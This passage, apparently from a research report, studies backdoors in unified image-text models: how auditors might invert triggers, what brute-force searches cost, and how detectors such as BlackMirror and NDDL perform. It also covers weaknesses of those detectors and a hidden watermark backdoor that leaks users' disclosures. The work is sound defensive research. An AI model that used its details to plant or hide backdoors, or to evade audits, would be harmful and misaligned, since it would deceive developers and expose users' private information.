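| Concept | The recovered text and the library | A named concept that evokes the text | The search returns a meaningless pattern, or the change is invisible |
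| Word | The concept, a detector for it and a list of words | Words that make the model draw it | Harmless names swamp the result, or the trigger isn't on the list |

#### Recovering the text

The auditor collects, say, 20 pictures of each of 2,000 concepts and has the model write about every picture. A string that recurs across pictures of smoking but appears nowhere else is suspicious. If the string follows 84% of suitable pictures, as it did with the anarchy symbol, about 17 of the 20 will produce it. At 100 tokens per reply, the model generates 4 million tokens and no images.

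A BAIT-style scan could look for weaker texts by trying every possible first token after a picture. It should average over pictures of one concept at a time, because smoking would account for only 0.05% of the pictures in an average over the whole library. But a scan of Liquid's base model took 40 minutes, so scanning 2,000 concepts separately would take about 56 days. The auditor would have to limit these scans to concepts that already look odd.

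If the backdoor changes only the tone of the text, no string recurs across outputs. The auditor could compare what the model writes about McDonald's with what it writes about other burger chains, but ordinary training data also favours some brands over others, so a difference in tone may not come from a backdoor.

#### Naming the concept

If the library's labels are good, the auditor has a rough idea of the concept, but pictures labelled "smoking" also contain faces, hands and bars. With a fixed text $\hat s$, the auditor can use the model to score every picture in the library by $p(\hat s \mid v)$ without generating any text. The auditor then looks for features that the highest-scoring pictures share and tests whether a feature matters by editing it out. The cigarette matters if removing it makes the text unlikely and removing the bar doesn't. Braun and colleagues used an image editor to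 add logos to ordinary scenes when preparing their attack, so suitable editing tools exist.

When no picture in the library makes the model produce the text, the auditor can construct one by optimisation. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) does this as a privacy attack, to reveal private training pictures. Given a model's weights, a prompt and a reply, it reconstructs an image that makes the reply likely, giving more weight to the reply's more informative tokens. This weighting should help with a planted link, since only the first few tokens of a web address depend much on the picture and most of the rest follows from them.

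However, the optimised picture may not look like anything. Wang and colleagues used small changes to unrelated photographs to activate backdoors that had been planted through text, so an optimised picture can produce the right reply without showing the attacker's concept. The auditor would then have a working visual trigger but no concept to take to the next stage. Choosing from a library of real pictures avoids this problem but misses any concept the library lacks.

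#### Finding the word

The auditor can now score a candidate word without generating pictures. Take two versions of a scene, $v^+$ with the concept and $v^-$ without it, and a prompt $t$ that describes the scene. The score of word $w$ is

$$g(w) = \log\frac{p(v^+ \mid t \oplus w)}{p(v^+ \mid t)} - \log\frac{p(v^- \mid t \oplus w)}{p(v^- \mid t)},$$

where $t \oplus w$ is the prompt with the word added. The score is positive if the word favours the version with the cigarette. Subtracting the second term removes most of the word's effect on the rest of the scene.

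Both pictures are fixed, so the model samples nothing and the gradient of the score with respect to the word's embedding is exact. The auditor can rank the whole vocabulary with the linear estimate that TIJO uses for trigger words, average the ranking over many scenes, and generate pictures only for the highest-ranked words.

This score has weaknesses too. Editing one object can change many of the picture's codes, as the re-encoding results suggest, and this noise could hide the word's effect. A linear estimate is also crude for comparing words that are far apart. An attacker might defeat the ranking by training the model as in GRASP, which removes the slope near the trigger in image classifiers.

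The candidate list also has to contain the trigger. A dictionary doesn't include triggers made by replacing an "o" with a Greek omicron. It also has no single entry for a trigger that is closer to a meaning than to a word, like the mentions of pregnancy in *The Poisoned Conversation*. In any case, names of the concept will fill the top of the ranking, and the auditor has to judge which of the other words don't belong there.

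Failure at this last stage wouldn't show that the model is safe. If pictures of smoking reliably make the model produce an invented link, the auditor has good reason to reject the checkpoint even without knowing about "cool".

### What the search would cost

The auditor could also try individual words, generating an image and text for each. Whether this is feasible depends on how often the backdoor works. In Liquid's smoking case, 65.1% of triggered runs produced both the visual target and the target text, and 78.2% produced the target text.

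With the right word in the prompt, three runs show the joint effect at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.349^3$, or about 96%. Looking only for the text raises this to 99%. At about 1,124 passes through the network per run, trying 50,000 words three times each takes

$$50{,}000 \times 3 \times 1{,}124 \approx 169 \text{ million passes}.$$

The search may still be practical. It would take about a day if one graphics processor handled 2,000 passes a second by generating many pictures together. That speed is an assumption, not a measured speed for Liquid. The table gives estimates for weaker backdoors under the same assumptions.

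| Backdoor | Joint success (%) | Runs per word for a 95% chance | Passes for 50,000 words | Time at 2,000 passes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, smoking | 65.1 | 3 | 169 million | 1 day |
| Liquid, McDonald's | 43.3 | 6 | 337 million | 2 days |
| Liquid, pear | 28.3 | 10 | 562 million | 3 days |
| Anole, rainbow flag | 15.4 | 18 | 1.0 billion | 6 days |
| Anole, anarchy symbol | 0.8 | 373 | 21 billion | 121 days |

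Brute force can therefore find a strong backdoor whose trigger is a common word. The search in the last row takes a lot of compute, but a backdoor that works less than once in a hundred attempts is of little use to the attacker. Longer triggers are a more serious obstacle. A list of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and running each pair three times would take more than a century on the same processor.

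The auditor also has to recognise the effect among 150,000 outputs. If a fixed link recurs, a string comparison finds it. If the auditor can only look for smoking in the pictures, false alarms become a problem. Liquid with only the first link planted drew smoking for 1.6% of prompts without the trigger. At that rate, about 2,400 of the 50,000 words would produce at least one smoking scene in three runs by chance. Requiring two scenes out of three leaves about 38 such words, but then the real trigger passes only 76% of the time. Further runs on the surviving words could separate the trigger from chance matches with little compute, but not from names of the concept, which legitimately pass every time.

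The split audit starts with supplied pictures to reduce the number of tokens it must generate. It generates 4 million, about a fortieth of the brute-force total, and also needs one pass to read each of the 40,000 pictures. This reduction depends on the library containing the concept.

### An experiment to test the split audit

Testing the audit requires many models, because its accuracy depends on false alarms as much as on detections. One feasible design would use 120 fine-tuned copies of Liquid, half of them backdoored. Braun and colleagues report that planting a backdoor took about eight hours on one graphics processor when done through the data, and about three and a half when done by controlling the training. With 30 models backdoored each way and 60 clean models trained on the same schedules, training all 120 would take about 690 processor-hours. Braun and colleagues estimate that developing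 the attack took a total of roughly 1,000 processor-hours.

The backdoored models should vary in ways that test each stage. Some triggers would be common words, and others would be the Greek letter omicron or two-word phrases. Some concepts would be missing from the auditor's picture library. The planted texts would include fixed links, slogans in several wordings and changes of tone. A smaller set based on Janus-Pro would show how much the results depend on how a model reads its own pictures.

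The experimenters should design the clean models with the same care. Twenty could be ordinary fine-tuned copies. Another 20 would have a harmless first link, such as a made-up name that produces a company's mascot, and the last 20 a harmless second link, such as pictures of a museum's paintings that lead to its web address. A shop might legitimately want both links in one model, so that its brand name produces a picture of the product and then the shop's address. That model would behave like one with a two-step backdoor. Only the developer's documentation could show that the links were intended, so the experimenters should count such models separately.

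The audit team should set its thresholds on a few models with other triggers and targets, then examine the 120 models without knowing which are backdoored. Even if the team raised no false alarms on the 60 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Each stage also needs its own test with a correct input, because a failed audit wouldn't otherwise show which stage to improve. The auditor tries to name the concept when given the real text, and to find the word when given the real concept. The experimenters know the trigger and target for the backdoored models, so they can also measure the four probabilities that separate the word's effect from the picture's.

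Tests of the split audit should compare it with simpler methods given the same computing time: BAIT without pictures, an end-to-end search with straight-through gradients, requests for thousands of concepts by name, and brute-force testing of words. The last two are strong baselines when the planted text is a fixed link. An auditor has no reason to use inversion if they find as many backdoors with as few false alarms.

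## Detection from generated images, prompts and activations

When a search for the trigger finds nothing, an auditor can still examine how the model handles particular prompts. Most such methods work at the input level, checking one prompt at a time. Researchers developed them for text-to-image diffusion models, mainly Stable Diffusion, and tested them on backdoors whose final effect is the generated image. For a two-step backdoor, the results apply directly only to the first step, from prompt to image.

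### Comparing pictures with each other

UFID is a black-box method that works best when a backdoor turns every triggered prompt into nearly the same picture. The auditor makes several slightly altered versions of a prompt, generates a picture from each, and measures how similar the pictures are. If they are much more alike than pictures from versions of a clean prompt would be, the auditor flags the prompt.

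*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) measured this similarity on several backdoored models. For an attack whose target is a fixed picture, it averaged 0.94 with the trigger and 0.82 without it. For an attack that replaces dogs with cats, the averages were 0.757 and 0.748. Pictures of a cat on a bed and a cat in the snow are barely more alike than two ordinary pictures, so UFID has almost nothing to detect. UFID would have the same trouble with pictures of a smoking street and a smoking kitchen.

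### Comparing the picture with the prompt

BlackMirror is also a black-box method, but it looks for differences between the prompt and the generated picture. Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog sleeps under a shady tree", with an invisible character at the start as the trigger, and the model draws a cat. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, a dog and a tree. A vision-language model describes the picture several times, and the auditor keeps the objects that appear in at least half of the descriptions, say a cat, a tree and a bench. The tree matches the prompt, but the cat and the bench are new and the dog is missing, so those three are suspicious.

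Most mismatches like these are harmless, because image generators often add things or leave them out. The auditor therefore checks which of them persist. Removing the tree from the prompt changes the scene but leaves the trigger in place. The model generates five new pictures from such altered prompts, and the vision-language model answers "Does the image contain a cat?" for each one. The stability score of a new object $o$ is

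$$s(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(o),$$

where $N$ is the number of new pictures and $p_i(o)$ is the probability of "yes" as opposed to "no" for picture $i$. For a missing object, the score uses $1 - p_i(o)$ instead. The auditor flags the prompt if the highest score is above 0.999. The bench will probably be absent from some of the new pictures, but the cat will be in all of them.

Separate questions cover patches and artistic styles. BlackMirror therefore doesn't need a fixed picture or the name of the target, but the change must be visible to the vision-language model and be one of these three kinds.

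The table compares the two methods on the same eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Caught" is the percentage of backdoor-activating prompts that the method flagged. "False alarms" is the percentage of other prompts that it flagged.

| Attack | Change to the picture | UFID: caught | UFID: false alarms | BlackMirror: caught | BlackMirror: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | dog becomes cat | 76 | 52 | 90 | 14 |
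| EvilEdit | cat becomes zebra | 67 | 38 | 86 | 10 |
| PaaS | dog becomes cat | 74 | 52 | 96 | 0 |
| Rickrolling | dog becomes cat | 100 | 60 | 100 | 4 |
| VillanDiffusion | one fixed picture | 83 | 0 | 100 | 28 |
| BadT2I | added patch | 84 | 60 | 96 | 16 |
| Rickrolling | black-and-white style | 65 | 68 | 100 | 20 |
| BadT2I | black-and-white style | 88 | 60 | 96 | 28 |

BlackMirror's average F1 was 89.5, compared with 72.3 for UFID, which did better only on the fixed picture. Most of BlackMirror's accuracy comes from checking persistence, which cut its average false alarm rate on clean prompts from 93% to 15%. Li and colleagues write that the false alarm rate stayed below 5% on BadT2I and EvilEdit, but their table gives 14% and 10%.

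These rates are imprecise. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 50 prompts per attack, so the 14% is probably 4 prompts out of 28, and the true rate could be from about 4% to 33%. The clean prompts also seem to have been given to backdoored models, so the test doesn't measure how often an auditor would find a persistent mismatch in a clean model.

In a second test with other targets, BlackMirror had a similar average F1 of 88.5 but caught only 52% of cases where a motorbike became a "bike". The words overlap in meaning, which probably makes the change hard to recognise from a list of objects.

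The threshold of 0.999 suits backdoors that work nearly every time. On Liquid, "cool" produced smoking in 68.4% of the pictures, so the chance that all five new pictures would show it is only about 15%. With a threshold of 0.5, three smoking scenes out of five would be enough, and the auditor would flag about 80% of the triggered prompts. But on the BadT2I dog-to-cat backdoor, lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised false alarms from 14% to 50%. With more pictures, the auditor could better estimate how often smoking appears, but could still flag harmless objects that the model adds most of the time.

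### Looking inside the network

An auditor with the model's weights can look for signs of a trigger before the picture is finished. Zhai and colleagues published one such method, NaviT2I, in 2025. It rests on the idea that a trigger word changes the network's activity more than its meaning would justify. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

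1. Run the prompt through the early part of the denoising process and record the activations of the network's neurons.
2. Mask one token of the prompt, run it again and measure how much the activations change. Repeat this for every token.
3. Adjust each change for the difference in meaning between the original prompt and the masked one.
4. Flag the prompt if one token stands out from the rest by more than tokens normally do in clean prompts.

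In simplified form, the score of token $i$ in prompt $x$ is

$$c_i = \frac{\|a(x) - a(x_{\setminus i})\|}{d(x, x_{\setminus i})},$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt with the token masked, $a$ gives the early activations and $d$ is the distance in meaning. The adjustment is necessary because masking an important noun should change the picture a great deal in any model.

In an invented example, "beautiful cat" makes the model draw a zebra, and the prompt is "a beautiful cat by the window". Masking "window" changes the activations by 6 and the meaning by 3, for a score of 6/3 = 2. Masking "beautiful" changes the activations by 9 but the meaning by only 1, for a score of 9/1 = 9. The auditor flags the prompt and suspects the word "beautiful".

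NaviT2I never compares finished pictures, so the backdoor doesn't have to produce a fixed output. However, the trigger must have a larger effect than its meaning would explain. "Cool" meets this requirement better than "tobacco", which should change a picture of a street considerably even in a clean model.

#### Learning what normal denoising looks like

NaviT2I looks for one particular anomaly, which another attack may not cause. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, model ordinary behaviour instead. Their method, NDDL, summarises each denoising step in a short list of numbers $r_t$, which describes the attention between text and picture, the unfinished picture itself and the network's noise estimate. The auditor trains a small network on clean prompts to predict the next summary from the current one. For a new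 prompt, the prediction error at step $t$ is

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\|r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\|^2,$$

where $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $d$ here is the length of the list. The auditor averages the error over short runs of steps and flags the prompt if the highest average is well above the usual level for clean prompts.

On BadT2I, the three parts of the summary together reached 99% accuracy, while attention alone reached 63.5% and the other two parts less than 60% each. The middle denoising steps were the most informative and the first steps the least, although NaviT2I gets its signal from the early steps.

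The table gives accuracy in per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack.

| Attack | UFID | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 71.5 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| EvilEdit | 62.5 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| MasqLoRA | 68.1 | 91.3 | 98.2 |
| Rickrolling | 62.0 | 88.0 | 98.2 |
| STEBA | 52.7 | 79.8 | 96.8 |

A fourth method, STEDF, came close to NDDL on the first four attacks and slightly beat it on BadT2I. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture, accuracy against Rickrolling fell to 91.2% for NDDL and 83.8% for NaviT2I, while UFID did worse than guessing.

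Rankings like these depend on who runs the comparison. The BlackMirror paper also reports a test of NaviT2I on EvilEdit, with the same trigger and Stable Diffusion version. NaviT2I caught 62% of triggered prompts and raised false alarms on 18% of clean ones, which works out to an accuracy of 72% rather than 94.8%. The gap could come from the prompts, which had different sources, or from how each team set up its rival's method.

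NDDL can also locate the trigger in a flagged prompt. The auditor replaces each word with several words that carry little meaning and checks whether the prediction error falls. This found every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of those with a sentence as the trigger. An auditor who already has a triggered prompt may therefore not need trigger inversion.

#### Turning up the attention

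Some newer attacks hide the trigger in a natural sentence, which leaves fewer visible anomalies. Li, Li and colleagues respond by disturbing the model on purpose. Their method, SET, acts on cross-attention, through which the words of the prompt influence each part of the picture. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the model converts them into weights:

$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V.$$

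Here $V$ holds the information from the words and $R^{\lambda}$ is what reaches the picture. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are normally about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores changes the weights to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the strongest word has more influence on the picture.

This scaling usually causes small, smooth changes for clean prompts and larger, less regular ones for triggered prompts. SET learns the normal range from a few clean prompts and flags anything outside it. Li, Li and colleagues report average gains of 9.1% in AUC and 6.5% in accuracy over the best earlier method, with the largest gains on hidden triggers.

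None of these white-box methods applies directly to Liquid, which has no denoising steps and processes words and image tokens in a single sequence instead of using cross-attention. NaviT2I's idea seems the easiest to transfer. The auditor could mask one word at a time and compare the activations as Liquid predicts the first image tokens, supplying the same earlier image tokens each time so that random sampling doesn't cause differences. There are no published results for this.

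### Finding a prompt to test

UFID, BlackMirror, NaviT2I, NDDL and SET all need a triggered prompt. A service that screens its users' requests can wait for one to arrive, but someone auditing a model before release has to supply one, which means trying many words if they don't know the trigger.

BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per prompt on two graphics processors with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Testing 50,000 words once each would take about 15 days, and a false-alarm rate of 15% would wrongly flag around 7,500 of them. The method is more useful when another search has already narrowed the list. The split audit of a two-step backdoor could do this by ranking words that favour a suspicious concept, and BlackMirror could then check whether the concept persists when the rest of the prompt changes.

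### Scanning the prompt

Checking the text of a prompt takes much less compute than generating an image. However, Braun and colleagues found that existing security scanners did not reliably detect either the trigger words or the Greek-letter triggers they had planted in unified models. "Cool", for example, is an ordinary word in a prompt and acts as a trigger only in the poisoned model.

*The Poisoned Conversation*, by the same team, gives detailed figures for a related problem, where the trigger is a personal disclosure in a chat, such as "I am pregnant". Braun and colleagues took 200 chats for each of four triggers and scanned every chat with and without the disclosure. In one version, the disclosure ran into the next sentence without punctuation, and in the other it was a separate sentence. The table gives the percentage of chats each scanner flagged.

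| Scanner | No disclosure | Disclosure without punctuation | Disclosure as a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gibberish detector | 18.5 | 46.1 | 19.0 |
| Invisible-character scanner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search for the known phrase | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard scan for instructions that try to manipulate a model, and a disclosure contains no such instructions. The gibberish detector responded only to the missing punctuation. Searching for the exact phrase works perfectly, but the auditor must already know the phrase.

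### Training on image-text pairs in both directions

A developer controls the training and so has an option that an auditor lacks. In the data-poisoning attack on unified models, both kinds of poisoned example contain the altered picture, and the attack relies on the model learning each pair in one direction only.

Braun and colleagues trained Liquid on the same poisoned data but reversed pairs at random, so that both directions were equally common. The model then also learned to produce the original "freedom" prompt after a picture of the anarchy symbol, and this prompt competed with the planted text. Joint success fell from 57.2% to 2.4% for that backdoor, from 48.4% to zero for the rainbow flag, and from 28.3% to 7.8% for the pear logo.

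The drop is larger than competition alone would suggest, since two texts that follow the same picture equally often should each appear about half the time. The comparison measures only how often the symbol and the text appeared together, so it doesn't show whether the model stopped drawing the symbol, stopped producing the text, or did both less often. Braun and colleagues say that the defence breaks the connection between picture and text but doesn't remove backdoors that affect only one of them. An auditor of such a model might therefore still find a word that makes it draw an unrequested symbol.

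Two-way training made the generated pictures slightly worse, raising the Fréchet Inception Distance by 0.9 to 1.5 points compared with the poisoned models trained in one direction. Scores on POPE, which tests models with questions about pictures, hardly changed. The team tested the defence only on Liquid and only against data poisoning.

The defence doesn't help against model poisoning, because an attacker who controls the training can leave it out. An auditor also can't easily apply it to a finished model, because it works by reversing the poisoned pairs, which the auditor doesn't have. Further training on clean pairs in both directions might weaken the backdoor, but that differs from the treatment the team tested.

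### Marks that nobody can see

In *The Poisoned Conversation*, the backdoored model generates a picture with an invisible watermark that reveals something the user disclosed earlier in the conversation. This watermark is harder to detect than any of the backdoors above. It works even if the user runs the model on their own computer, as long as the picture later becomes public.

Braun and colleagues put up to three unrelated exchanges between the disclosure and the request for a picture. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures that the attacker's decoder detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each range covers the results for the different numbers of exchanges.

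| Disclosure | OmniGen2 | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| Being Hindu | 98.6–99.6 | 91.4–98.2 |
| Having depression | 100 | 94.2–99.8 |
| Being pregnant | 58.6–80.4 | 95.8–98.0 |
| Average of ten others | 41.7–60.0 | 72.9–92.4 |

Changing the subject does little to protect the user, and in several cases the decoder did better after one or more unrelated exchanges. Ordinary image processing doesn't reliably remove the mark either. Across seven changes, including resizing, blurring and JPEG compression, average detection at a 5% false-alarm rate fell by less than one percentage point. JPEG compression reduced detection the most, and for one political disclosure on OmniGen2 it cut detection at a 1% false-alarm rate from 100% to 67%.

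Averaged over all disclosures, the decoder has a detection rate of 70% with 1% false alarms, but one flagged picture is still poor evidence about a person. If one picture in a hundred follows the disclosure, only about 41% of the pictures the decoder flags will come from such a chat. An attacker who collects several pictures from the same user could do better.

Benchmarks do little to reveal the attack. The altered models scored the same as the originals on POPE because the attack doesn't change the part of the model that answers questions about images. Image quality also stayed mostly close to that of the originals.

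UFID and BlackMirror have no signal to detect here, because the images vary normally and show only what the user asked for. The image request is also the same whether or not the user disclosed anything, so scanning that request alone can't reveal the backdoor.

Braun and colleagues trained two simple classifiers for three disclosures on each model, using image statistics such as noise and frequency patterns to separate marked pictures from clean ones. The AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. The classifiers were trained on hundreds of marked pictures from the same backdoored model, which an auditor wouldn't have. The team calls the test a baseline rather than a reliable defence.

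An auditor with the weights could try comparing pairs of chats that differ only in one disclosure, generating both pictures from the same starting noise. The attacker's mark for a given disclosure is always the same, so averaging the differences over many pairs might make it stand out, much as searches for noise triggers look for a constant shift. But the auditor would have to guess the disclosure first, and the average would also include any ordinary effect the chat has on the picture. For example, in the unmodified OmniGen2, a mention of pregnancy sometimes visibly changed a later picture. Nobody appears to have tested comparing chats this way as a defence.

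Braun and colleagues recommend that users keep sensitive conversations separate from requests for pictures. In a new chat, even a backdoored model has no earlier disclosures in its context to encode in a picture.
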